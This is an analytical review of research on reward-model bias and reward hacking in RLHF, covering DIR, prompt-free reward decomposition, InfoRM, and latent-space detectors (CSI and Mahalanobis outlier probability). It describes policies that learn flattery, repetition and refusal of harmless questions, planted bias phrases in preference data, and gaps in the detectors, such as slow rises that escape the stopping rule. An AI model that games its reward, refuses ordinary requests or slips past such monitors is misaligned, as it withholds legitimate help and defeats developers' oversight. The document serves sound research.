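To test DIR, researchers added the words "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. In the most severe condition, they altered 80% of the data, adding the phrase to the preferred response 70% of the time and to the rejected response otherwise. For the test, they added the phrase only to rejected responses. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on unaltered pairs to 79.7%, while DIR's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

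Part of DIR's advantage must have another cause. Li and colleagues also ran a condition in which the phrase appeared equally often on preferred and rejected responses, so it carried no information about the label. DIR's overall accuracy was still about three points higher than the standard model's at every level of contamination. The penalty may act as a general regulariser, or the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs, which Li and colleagues do not estimate.

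The formatting experiment produced the largest effect. Li and colleagues added false comparisons, about 2% of the total, to 71,600 ordinary ones. In each false comparison, a bold or list-formatted response beat a plain one. The two texts in the bold pairs were otherwise identical, so only formatting could explain those labels. This small share was enough to bias the standard reward model, which preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. The model trained with DIR preferred them in 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

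Deleting the false pairs worked about as well, with 49.0% for bold and 52.5% for lists. Li and colleagues point out that deletion lowered accuracy by four to eight points in all four RewardBench categories, whereas DIR raised it in three and lowered it in one. But that is a surprisingly large loss from removing 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled. Either the benchmark is itself biased towards formatted answers, or results vary a good deal between training runs.

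Real preference data contains several biases at once, and DIR can handle them by adding a separate classifier and penalty for each. The table shows the results for length and flattery when Li and colleagues altered 40% of the HelpSteer3 data, with a weight of 1 on each penalty.

| Penalty | Length-reward correlation | RM-Bench accuracy | Accuracy when the wrong answer flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
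| None | 0.481 | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.424 | 68.4% | not reported |
| Flattery only | not reported | not reported | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.445 | 70.0% | 84.4% |

Combining the two penalties gave the best general accuracy, but each penalty reduced its own bias less than it did alone. For flattery, the gain over the standard model fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. At 80% contamination, it fell only from 6.5 points to 5.4. Two penalties are too few to tell how this loss of effectiveness would grow if more were added.

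### Separating what depends on the prompt

A single criterion that covered many biases might make it unnecessary to list them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a criterion: whether a preference between two responses depends on the prompt. Long answers, bold text and stock flattery can all raise a score regardless of the prompt.

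Standard training allows this because a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by scoring the responses alone. Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an existing reward model, by replacing the prompts in its training data with randomly chosen ones. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values, although most of the responses no longer answered the prompt.

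Their method splits the score gap for a pair of responses into two parts:

G(x) = F + D(x)

G(x) is the gap under prompt x. F is the prompt-free gap, which is the same for every prompt, and D(x) is the prompt-related gap. Many values of F would satisfy this equation, and mutual information serves to choose among them. A preference drawn from D must have zero mutual information with the preference that the reward model shows on average over prompts. A preference drawn from F must share no more information with the model's full preference than with that average. A constant D would meet both conditions trivially, so Mao and colleagues also require the preference drawn from D to have the greatest possible entropy. They prove that the solution satisfies

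average over prompts of σ(G(x) − F) = ½

Once F is subtracted, the reward model favours neither response until it is given the prompt. The left side falls steadily as F rises, so a binary search can find F without training another network. If a pair has gaps of 3, 2 and 1 under three equally likely prompts, F is 2. For the prompt with a gap of 3, subtracting F leaves a prompt-related gap of 1.

A plain average of the gaps would give the same answer here but can be badly wrong in other cases. Mao and colleagues give the example of a response that scores a million points higher for one prompt in a thousand and one point lower for all the others. The average gap is about 1,000 in the response's favour, although it loses on almost every prompt. The sigmoid limits the influence of extreme values, so the equation gives an F of about −1.

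The result depends heavily on how much weight each prompt receives. In theory, a prompt's weight is the probability that it gave rise to these two responses. For a long and specific answer, the original prompt has nearly all of that probability, and F would then equal the entire gap. When Mao and colleagues cannot compute the probabilities, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. The split between F and D therefore depends partly on how much weight the developer chooses to give unrelated prompts.

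Mao and colleagues use F to choose which pairs to train on, rather than adding it to the loss. At each step, the algorithm computes F for each sampled pair, as the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's, and updates the reward model only on pairs below a threshold. It returns the others to the pool, where they get a limited number of further chances. When F is low or negative, the model's prompt-free preference either barely favours the preferred response or favours the rejected one. Training on such pairs should either make the model rely more on the prompt or weaken an existing bias. The threshold follows a running average of the boundary between high and low values in each batch.

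The simplest test used a dataset in which the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. Under standard training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for pairs with a long winner and shrank for pairs with a short winner. The new method selected more pairs with short winners and kept the gap close to zero for both groups. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, but both figures are low, since guessing gives about 50%.

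In another test, Mao and colleagues copied half of the original pairs, reversed the preference in each copy and added an instruction to the prompt that made the reversed preference correct. For instance, if the longer response was originally preferred, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible answer. A reward model that ignored the prompt would receive contradictory labels. On the mixture, standard training reached 46.4% on RewardBench and the new method reached 51.6%, nearly the 52.0% that standard training reached on the original data alone.

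The gains were larger with 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. On RewardBench, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B rose from 72% to 82%, and one based on Mistral 7B from 66% to 75%. RRM, a method that adds artificially recombined pairs to the training data, reached 77% and 70% respectively. Mao and colleagues also used reward models trained on a different dataset to choose the best of 32 responses from a Llama 3 policy. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 35.8% with standard training to 44.7% with their method. These are averages over three training runs. The policy tests used only best-of-n sampling and DPO, so they don't show how well the reward model would work under prolonged reinforcement learning.

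### The unwanted part must be known in advance

Both methods need a definition of what should not affect the reward. DIR needs a label on every training pair. Length takes no effort to label, and the planted phrases and formatting came with perfect labels. Flattery in ordinary data takes many forms, and a developer would need annotators or another model to find it. The penalty would not cover any flattery they missed, and labelling mistakes would make the classifier less accurate. *GUARD*, which penalises mutual information between reward scores and categories of harm, has the same requirement, since experts must first define the categories.

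Mao and colleagues avoid labels by defining bias more broadly, but their definition fits the problem only roughly. Some good qualities hardly depend on the prompt. A clear explanation is usually better than a muddled one, and a false statement is false whatever the question. The method trains the reward model less on pairs where it already recognises such differences. Some biases, by contrast, depend entirely on the prompt. No reward model could detect from the response alone that it flatters the user by agreeing with their stated opinion, so the method would treat a preference for such agreement as legitimate and prompt-related.

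The larger difficulty is that developers do not know all the biases in their reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models and found that the familiar problems with length and sycophancy persisted. They also discovered biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of answers. DIR could in principle penalise either bias, but only after someone had found it and labelled the training data for it.

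## Does the bottleneck reduce overoptimisation in experiments?

In simulation, Miao and colleagues found that the gold reward kept rising with InfoRM but began to fall with a standard reward model. On real preference data, policies trained with InfoRM nearly always beat those trained with a standard reward model alone, but did not always beat those trained with a KL penalty as well. Li and colleagues, who used InfoRM as a baseline for DIR, found that it gave almost no gain on general benchmarks but reduced reliance on a planted bias. Developers can use a bottleneck without first finding and labelling such biases.

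### A simulation with a known gold reward

The 2024 simulation follows the design of Gao and colleagues, which replaces human judges with a fixed gold model. Miao and colleagues built the gold model from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2. The policy and the proxy reward models came from Pythia, a family of smaller language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion.

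All the training data came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. The researchers trained the SFT model on 10,000 example answers and the gold model on 20,000 comparisons. The SFT model then wrote two new responses to each instruction in those comparisons, the gold model ranked them, and the researchers trained the proxies on these rankings. Another 20,000 instructions served as prompts for PPO. To imitate disagreement among annotators, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed.

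With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell late in training. Label noise made training with this model much less stable. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising whether or not the labels were noisy.

A gold reward that is still rising when training ends may peak later. In the worked example for the formula of Gao and colleagues, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moved the peak from a divergence of 20 nats to about 106. A run that stopped at 80 nats would show the reward falling in the first case and still rising in the second, though both curves eventually fall. The simulation made one pass over the prompts (1,250 batches of 16), so it shows that InfoRM postpones the decline beyond that point, but not that InfoRM prevents it.

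The bottleneck's loss may explain the result with noisy labels. The gold model always ranks the same two responses the same way, so in principle the text predicts every clean label. A perfect reward model could therefore lower the average loss from 0.69 nats to zero. When 25% of the labels are reversed at random, even a perfect model can lower it by only 0.13 nats. At β = 0.1, the combined KL divergence of two responses can then average at most 1.3 nats, compared with 6.9 for clean labels. The same β thus compresses noisy data more strongly, which leaves less room for features that fit the reversed labels by chance, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

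Miao and colleagues ran two further tests with the noisy labels. In the first, they varied the size of the proxy. Adding the bottleneck raised the final gold reward more than enlarging a standard reward model did, and InfoRM also improved with size. In the second, they replaced the AlpacaFarm prompts in PPO with prompts from Flan, a large collection of language tasks. The final gold reward dropped sharply with the standard reward model but stayed fairly stable with InfoRM. The gold model was trained on AlpacaFarm too, so its scores are a less certain measure of quality on Flan, but this applies equally to both methods.

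The researchers also tried a range of KL penalties with the standard reward model, again with noisy labels. Raising the coefficient to 0.001 made training more stable and improved the result, but higher values lowered the final gold reward. InfoRM did better than the standard model at every setting. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so this result suggests that stopping the standard run before its gold reward fell would not have matched InfoRM either.

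### Judged comparisons on human preferences

Real preference data have no gold reward, so Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They started from Vicuna-7B, trained the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and took the PPO prompts from the same dataset. A separate experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for one position.

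Two of the baselines combine several reward models. The ensemble averages their scores and subtracts a penalty that grows with their disagreement. WARM averages their parameters to produce a single network. Each table cell gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won, followed by the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
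|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0 – 16.0 | 57.1 – 16.6 | 48.9 – 20.2 | 73.1 – 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 – 12.0 | 54.2 – 13.3 | 45.1 – 23.5 | 70.4 – 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 – 19.5 | 44.3 – 11.4 | 38.5 – 26.3 | 68.6 – 9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1 – 23.8 | 49.3 – 15.9 | 37.3 – 24.9 | 61.4 – 10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1 – 25.5 | 49.3 – 12.2 | 30.3 – 29.2 | 63.1 – 18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every case, although it nearly tied with WARM on AlpacaFarm. AlpacaFarm is the only test of the dialogue policies that uses prompts from outside the training data, and InfoRM's lead over every opponent is smaller there than on either Anthropic test. One would expect a larger lead on AlpacaFarm if compression helped most on unfamiliar prompts. However, the opponents may have overoptimised less on AlpacaFarm, leaving InfoRM less to improve.

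The researchers gave the baselines a fair chance by trying three learning rates for the standard model and WARM, and five KL coefficients. The table shows each baseline at the setting that did best against InfoRM. On the helpful prompts, InfoRM won 62.0% of comparisons against the KL baseline with a coefficient of 0.1, 49.0% with 0.001 and 52.9% with 0.0001. The best coefficient was therefore 0.001, as in the simulation. InfoRM had an advantage on Anthropic-Harmless, because the researchers compared its settings using GPT-4's judgements on that test.

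The bottleneck also helps when combined with the other methods. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on the helpful prompts, and WARM with InfoRM beat ordinary WARM by 47.6% to 17.2%. Averaging doesn't remove biases that the models share, so a method that changes what each model learns could still help.

All these results depend on GPT-4's judgement, and Miao and colleagues warn that the win rates vary with the wording of its instructions. Such judges are often biased towards long answers. That bias would probably count against InfoRM, because its policies write shorter answers than those trained with the standard model.

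### Four more language models

In 2025, Miao and colleagues repeated the dialogue experiment with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, before training the reward models on the Anthropic data. PPO used roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts. The researchers had found that overoptimisation was more common on the harmless prompts, many of which ask for something dangerous. In one typical failure, the policy refuses ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones. The researchers also added a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts.

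The experiments compared InfoRM with six baselines: the standard reward model with and without a KL penalty, WARM, and three kinds of ensemble, which used the average score, the lowest score or an average reduced for disagreement. Across four language models and four test sets, InfoRM won more often than it lost in 92 of the 96 comparisons. Against the standard reward model without a KL penalty, its results ranged from 40.5% wins and 20.1% losses for Llama 3 on the helpful prompts to 75.5% wins and 8.6% losses for Mistral on the same prompts.

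All four exceptions were comparisons on safety prompts between InfoRM and the standard reward model with a KL penalty. The table gives InfoRM's wins and losses against this baseline.

| Language model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 45.2 – 19.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 | 39.6 – 24.6 |
| Mistral | 70.5 – 9.1 | 61.5 – 13.4 | 37.6 – 32.9 | 39.6 – 32.0 |
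| Qwen2.5 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 44.8 – 19.5 | 29.7 – 37.8 | 31.5 – 35.5 |
| Llama 3 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 56.4 – 10.6 | 25.1 – 27.3 | 24.0 – 27.1 |

The losses for Llama 3 are small, with nearly half the comparisons tied, and could be due to chance. The gap of 8 points for Qwen2.5 on Anthropic-Harmless is harder to attribute to chance. Both safety tests were run on the same policies, so the results on PKU-SafeRLHF don't independently confirm those on Anthropic-Harmless. The tables also give no estimate of how much the results would vary between training runs.

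The KL penalty seems to have helped the standard reward model on safety prompts but hurt it on helpful ones. With Llama 3, InfoRM won 69.2% of comparisons on Anthropic-Harmless against the standard reward model alone but only 25.1% once that model had a KL penalty. On the helpful prompts, adding the penalty raised InfoRM's wins from 40.5% to 63.1%. A coefficient strong enough to prevent bad changes on one kind of prompt can also prevent good changes on another. A different coefficient would probably have changed both results, so InfoRM's wide margins on helpful prompts and its losses on safety prompts may both partly reflect the choice of coefficient.

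Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare each policy with its SFT model during training. With the standard reward model, the policy's win rate fell markedly in the later stages. With InfoRM, it stayed stable on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful but declined somewhat on Anthropic-Harmless. The researchers call this decline residual hacking, and it is the clearest evidence that the bottleneck reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it. They add a penalty on distance in the latent space to address the remaining hacking.

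### One experiment in two papers

The 2025 paper presents another comparison as a test of robustness, in which PPO uses two helpful prompts for every harmless one to lower the risk of reward hacking. It gives eight results on the Anthropic data for InfoRM without the latent penalty, against the standard reward model, the KL penalty, the ensemble and WARM. Six are identical to those published in 2024. The other two differ by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points in the share of wins, which makes the percentages add up to 100. All eight are evidently the 2024 results and should not count as a replication.

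If the description is right, the overlap means that the 2024 policies also trained on two helpful prompts for every harmless one. Vicuna in 2024 can then be roughly compared with Llama 2 in 2025, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM's lead over the standard reward model rose from 41 percentage points in 2024 to 56 in 2025, when the share of harmless prompts was larger, but its lead over the standard model with a KL penalty fell from 33 points to 6.5. Training on more of these prompts apparently hurt InfoRM less than the standard model alone, but more than the standard model with a KL penalty. Other details of the two experiments may also have differed.

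### Accuracy on new comparisons

Miao and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, by checking how often they scored the better of two answers higher. On held-out pairs from the Anthropic data, InfoRM and the standard model were almost equally accurate. They differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons. In the other, which used Llama 3 on the harmless pairs, InfoRM was 2.4 points more accurate.

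InfoRM did better on data from other sources. The table shows its gain over the standard model in percentage points.

| Language model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | HelpSteer | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

All 16 differences favour InfoRM, but they are not fully independent, because each row compares the same two reward models. The Llama 2 results on TruthfulQA and the Anthropic data are again those from 2024. Many of the gains are also small. Eisenstein and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.8 points between otherwise identical reward models on a summarisation task, so a gain of half a point on RM-Bench is weak evidence on its own. A weaker preference for elaborate answers might also barely change the RM-Bench total, because gains on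 the hard pairs would offset losses on the easy ones.

InfoRM is as accurate as the standard model on familiar data and more accurate elsewhere, as we would expect if the standard model relies on features that are useful only in its own training data. But we can learn little from these gains about what happens during reinforcement learning. InfoRM's gain on RewardBench was almost the same for Llama 3 and Mistral, yet on the helpful prompts the InfoRM policy beat the standard policy by 20 points with Llama 3 and by 67 with Mistral.

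### Compression strength and latent size

InfoRM uses noisy sampling and a small scoring network at every value of β, so comparing values shows whether the penalty itself matters. Miao and colleagues ran PPO with several settings and measured how often the trained policy beat the SFT model on Anthropic-Harmless, excluding ties. The best results came from β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions. In 2025, β = 0.1 was again the best value for Llama 2, this time on the helpful prompts.

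The bottleneck removes little at β = 0.01, so the improvement at 0.1 suggests that compression itself helps, beyond the change in architecture. It is less clear how much compression is too much, because 0.1 was the highest of the three candidate values of β in the training details. Miao and colleagues report that their measure of reward hacking stays low at β = 0.1 and above.

The effect of latent size is harder to explain. At β = 0.1, a representation has room for only about four dimensions like those in the earlier example, so 32 should be more than enough. If 128 dimensions really work better, it is probably because a larger space makes training easier, not because the reward model has to store more information. The difference could also be due to variation between runs.

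### InfoRM in another team's tests

Li and colleagues tested InfoRM under quite different conditions, using the same two starting policies and nine benchmarks as for DIR. With InfoRM, the Llama 3.1 policy averaged 62.80, compared with 62.83 in the column labelled "Base". The policy that began with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 55.34, compared with 55.68 in the same column.

The paper does not define "Base". It is most likely the policy before PPO, because the appendix uses "base model" in that sense when comparing trained policies with their starting points. The baselines also include a reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so the column could instead show a policy trained with that model. The first reading would mean that PPO with InfoRM left general ability unchanged, while the second would mean only that adding the bottleneck made no difference to it.

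A low TriviaQA score pulls down InfoRM's average for the Llama 3.1 policy. The score was 30.6 with InfoRM and 32.6 in the Base column, but between 47 and 56 with every other reward method. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policies so many new facts, so the higher scores may come from a change in how they presented their answers. Without TriviaQA, the average is 66.8 for InfoRM, 66.6 for Base, 65.1 for the standard Skywork reward model and 67.5 for DIR. For the other policy, no single benchmark accounts for the gap in this way.

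Comparisons by language-model judges were less favourable. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, InfoRM's policies beat their starting points in 51.9% and 46.9% of cases. With 80 questions and a verdict on each turn, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result differs clearly from 50%. DIR reached 56.9% and 56.3%.

On AlpacaEval, the Llama 3.1 policy trained with InfoRM had a win rate of 25.2% against a GPT-4 model, compared with 29.4% for the policy trained with the Skywork reward model. After correction for length, the rates were 11.0% and 13.2%. For the policy that began with only supervised fine-tuning, the raw rates were 5.8% and 10.2%, but the corrected rates were 3.7% and 3.9%, so most of the raw gap came from answer length. DIR had the highest corrected rate for both policies.

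These results don't directly contradict those of Miao and colleagues, because the two teams tested different things. Li and colleagues used a curated preference dataset and compared policies only at the end of training. The standard Skywork reward model slightly raised the average benchmark score of both policies, so these averages show no collapse for a bottleneck to prevent. InfoRM had its largest advantages where the standard model failed badly, with reversed labels in the simulation and on harmless prompts in 2025. Each team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than its competitor's.

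InfoRM was also slower to train in these tests. It took 75 minutes, about 50% longer than a standard reward model and slightly longer than DIR. Memory use rose only from 55 to 58 gigabytes.

### A planted bias that InfoRM was not told about

The flattery experiment is a more favourable test for InfoRM, because the bias is known and the standard reward model clearly learns it. Li and colleagues varied how many training pairs contained the planted phrase and how often it appeared in the preferred response. DIR was given a label for the phrase on every pair, while InfoRM had only the preferences.

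In each of the nine conditions, accuracy was measured on unaltered test pairs, on pairs in which the wrong answer contained the phrase, and on all pairs together. InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model in 25 of the 27 comparisons and equally accurate in the other two. Its overall accuracy averaged 2.3 points higher than the standard model's, compared with 3.3 points for DIR. InfoRM therefore achieved about 70% of DIR's improvement without any information about which phrase to ignore.

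Part of this improvement is unrelated to flattery. InfoRM was still 1.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than the standard model in conditions where the phrase carried no information about the label. The change in accuracy when the wrong answer contains the phrase is a better measure of reliance on it. The table shows this change, in percentage points, for conditions where 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

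| How often the phrase was on the preferred response | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| 70% | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

A reward model that ignored the phrase would show no change. The standard model learned to use it in both directions. When the phrase usually marked the rejected response in training, its presence on the wrong answer made the test easier, and when it usually marked the preferred response, the test became harder. In the middle row there was nothing to learn, so DIR's change of 4.1 points roughly indicates the size of the random variation. InfoRM's changes are all smaller than that, and they also stay within 2.4 points in the conditions with fewer altered pairs. The results therefore show no clear sign that InfoRM used the phrase.

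This result fits the earlier calculation of which features survive compression, which gave a threshold of β = 0.16 for a property that identifies the winner in 70% of all pairs. A phrase that is absent from some pairs carries less information about the labels overall, so its threshold is lower. It is between 0.10 and 0.13 when 80% of pairs contain the phrase and below 0.07 when 40% do. At the recommended β of 0.1, the bottleneck should remove the phrase almost entirely in the first case and entirely in the second.

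The same calculation implies that the bottleneck removed the phrase because it was a weak predictor of the preferred response, not because it was irrelevant to quality. If the phrase had marked the preferred response 90% of the time in the same 80% of pairs, the threshold would be above 0.4, and the bottleneck would have kept it. Li and colleagues did not test a correlation that strong. They also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy that could learn to flatter.

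## Can outliers in the latent space reveal reward hacking?

Outliers in InfoRM's latent space can reveal obvious reward hacking, in which a policy refuses harmless questions, repeats itself or goes off topic. In 2024, Miao and colleagues observed that such responses lie far from anything the SFT model writes, and they have since based two measures on this. Neither measure has a published false-alarm rate, and no experiment shows that either can detect subtler failures such as flattery.

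Developers need such a signal because they have no gold reward to track in real training. The KL divergence from the SFT model takes little compute to track, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone without changing this divergence much.

### Hacked responses lie apart

Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label hacked responses, instructing it to look for three signs: severe repetition, refusal of an ordinary question out of excessive concern about safety, and extensive digression. They passed responses from the SFT model and the trained policy through InfoRM's encoder and plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. Most of the hacked responses lay far from the SFT model's responses, which overlapped with the policy's other responses.

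InfoRM doesn't have to be the reward model used to train the policy. In the clearest examples, the researchers trained the policy against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to encode its responses. They found the same pattern with 16 sets of prompts. In 2025, Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis with four language models and 15 of those sets, which include general instructions, factual questions and safety prompts. These 60 combinations are not independent tests, because the policies all trained on the same Anthropic prompts and GPT-4 applied the same three criteria throughout.

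Some published examples suggest why the separation is so clear. When users asked about keeping a chinchilla, the value of imported cars and feeding wild deer, a policy trained with a standard reward model gave nearly the same refusal each time, then repeatedly advised the user to seek help and support. The SFT model answered all three questions. A policy that gives one stock reply to many different questions will produce a tight group of similar vectors, well away from those of the SFT model's varied answers.

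However, GPT-4 looked for hacking only in the trained policy's responses, so the labels have no control group. The SFT model can show the same faults. For example, its answer about chinchillas gives the same passage twice, which could count as severe repetition if a trained policy had written it. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people agreed with GPT-4's labels over 95% of the time, but what this means depends on how common hacking was. If only 5% of responses were hacked, labelling every response as normal would also be right 95% of the time.

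Outliers in a standard reward model's latent space were a less reliable sign of reward hacking. The points are more dispersed, and GPT-4 considered some of the outliers normal. Miao and colleagues attribute InfoRM's advantage to compression, which leaves a more compact latent space. Their robustness test complicates this explanation, because hacked responses were outliers at every value of β they tried. If these were the three values used elsewhere in the paper, the weakest compression setting allowed about 500 bits per response, which is hardly a constraint. The small number of latent dimensions might matter as much as the information removed.

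### The Cluster Separation Index

The measure from 2024 is the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). Developers compute it from the policy's responses to a set of test prompts, in three steps:

1. Encode the responses with InfoRM and group them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without knowing their number in advance. Average the vectors in each cluster to find its centre.
2. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from each centre to the nearest response by the SFT model.
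3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

With nᵢ responses in cluster i and a distance of dᵢ from its centre to the nearest SFT response, the index is

CSI = Σ nᵢ dᵢ

Suppose the test set has 100 prompts, and early in training all the responses belong to clusters at a distance of 0.2, so the CSI is 20. If ten responses later form a cluster at a distance of 6, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 78. The index grows with the number of responses, so its values are only comparable between test sets of the same size.

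The CSI can miss isolated outliers. DBSCAN leaves such points outside every cluster, and the usual software gives them all the same label. The published pseudocode treats each label as a cluster, so it would average these points together. If the ten distant responses were isolated, with five on either side of the SFT responses, their average could fall near the SFT responses and the CSI would return to about 20. The CSI therefore works best when hacked responses resemble one another, as the stock refusals do.

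On the Anthropic-Helpful prompts, the CSI of a policy trained with a standard reward model rose abruptly between 600 and 700 training steps and then stayed high. With InfoRM, it remained much lower throughout. Outliers appeared in the plots at the same time as the jump, and Miao and colleagues found the same agreement on the other prompt sets. This confirms that the CSI tracks outliers, which is expected because both are computed from the same vectors. The evidence connecting the CSI with hacking still depends on GPT-4's labels.

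Miao and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping training automatically. Let Cₜ be the CSI at evaluation t, and let Δₜ = |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁| be the change since the previous evaluation. Training stops when

Δₜ / (average of all earlier changes) > 10

If the CSI goes from 20 to 22, then 21, then 23, the average change is about 1.7. A jump to 78 is a change of 55, about 33 times the average, so training stops. A steady rise would not trigger the rule. If the CSI gained 5 at every evaluation, each change would equal the average, even as the index climbed past 78. The rule also stops training only after a jump, so developers would need to return to an earlier checkpoint to recover a policy without the outliers.

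The researchers acknowledge that the CSI reacts with some delay and requires the policy to answer separate test prompts during training. They call for a lighter, real-time measure, and their later measure comes closer to this.

### A distance that allows for spread

The 2025 paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is for a particular cloud of points. Let μ be the average latent vector of the SFT responses and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. A response with latent vector s has the distance

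D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

When the dimensions are uncorrelated, this means dividing each deviation by the standard deviation in that dimension, then squaring, adding and taking the square root. Suppose the SFT responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one dimension and 0.5 in another. A response 2 units from the centre in the wide dimension has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while one 2 units away in the narrow dimension has a distance of 4. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

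Miao and colleagues compared three distance measures on the AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama 2. Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from both the SFT responses and the policy's normal ones. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distances, which depend only on a vector's direction, were nearly all close to zero. The CSI uses Euclidean distance, so this comparison is a reason to prefer the newer measure, although the CSI measures distance to the nearest SFT response rather than to the centre.

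The bottleneck may explain why allowing for spread helps so much. At β = 0.1, most latent dimensions contain almost no information about the text, so their means barely vary between SFT responses. If the standard deviation of the means in such a dimension is 0.1, a response with a mean of 0.5 is five standard deviations from the centre. This holds only if the distance is computed from the means alone, as the published formula suggests. With sampling noise included, the standard deviation would be about 1, and the same response would be only about half a standard deviation from the centre.

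### From a distance to a test

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that lie too far out to pass for SFT responses. Its threshold comes from a standard statistical result. If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution in K dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of K squared, independent standard normal numbers. It gives a p-value for each response, which is the probability that an SFT response would lie at least as far from the centre. MOP is then

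MOP = (number of responses with p < 0.01) / (total number of responses)

With 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 for SFT responses and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of them. A policy identical to the SFT model would therefore have an MOP of 1%. If a policy's harmless responses resemble the SFT model's, the test would by design flag 1% of those too.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 responses are hacked and the test flags all five. It will also flag about ten normal responses, so two thirds of the flagged responses will be normal. If 200 responses are hacked and the test flags them all, it will also flag only about eight normal ones. So MOP is better suited to showing that a training run has gone wrong than to identifying the first few hacked responses.

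Because there are so many dimensions, the test is also insensitive to a change in only one of them. The table shows the effect of shifting a response in a single direction while it otherwise varies as SFT responses do. The shift is measured in standard deviations of the SFT responses.

| Shift | Average squared distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 1% |
| 3 | 137 | about 4% |
| 5 | 153 | about 21% |
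| 8 | 192 | about 85% |
| 10 | 228 | about 99% |

A test on the affected direction alone would flag about 99% of responses with a shift of 5. But developers would have to know that direction beforehand, and a general detector is meant to work without that knowledge.

In the experiments with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, while with InfoRM it stayed low throughout. Miao and colleagues show these curves for four language models on three sets of prompts, and for Llama 2 on all 15 sets. Once the developer has stored μ and Σ, finding the distance for a new response takes little computation beyond encoding the response, which InfoRM already does if it is the reward model.

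The most convincing evidence comes from using MOP to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues did this for a Llama 2 policy trained with a standard reward model, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the SFT model's. Early stopping substantially raised the win rate on both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, bringing it above that of a policy trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4's preference is measured separately from the latent space, so this result shows that MOP is useful in practice.

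It doesn't show that developers need InfoRM to get that value. The experiment has no comparison with stopping after a fixed number of steps, or at a chosen KL divergence. It also covers only one language model and two sets of mostly helpful prompts, although the researchers found that hacking was more common on harmless ones. The paper does not give the MOP threshold they used.

### How many alarms are false?

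Both papers support their detection claims mainly with plots. The 1% rate holds only for responses that resemble the SFT model's, and reinforcement learning is meant to change the responses. A shift of five standard deviations produces the same share of flagged responses whether padding or clearer explanations caused it.

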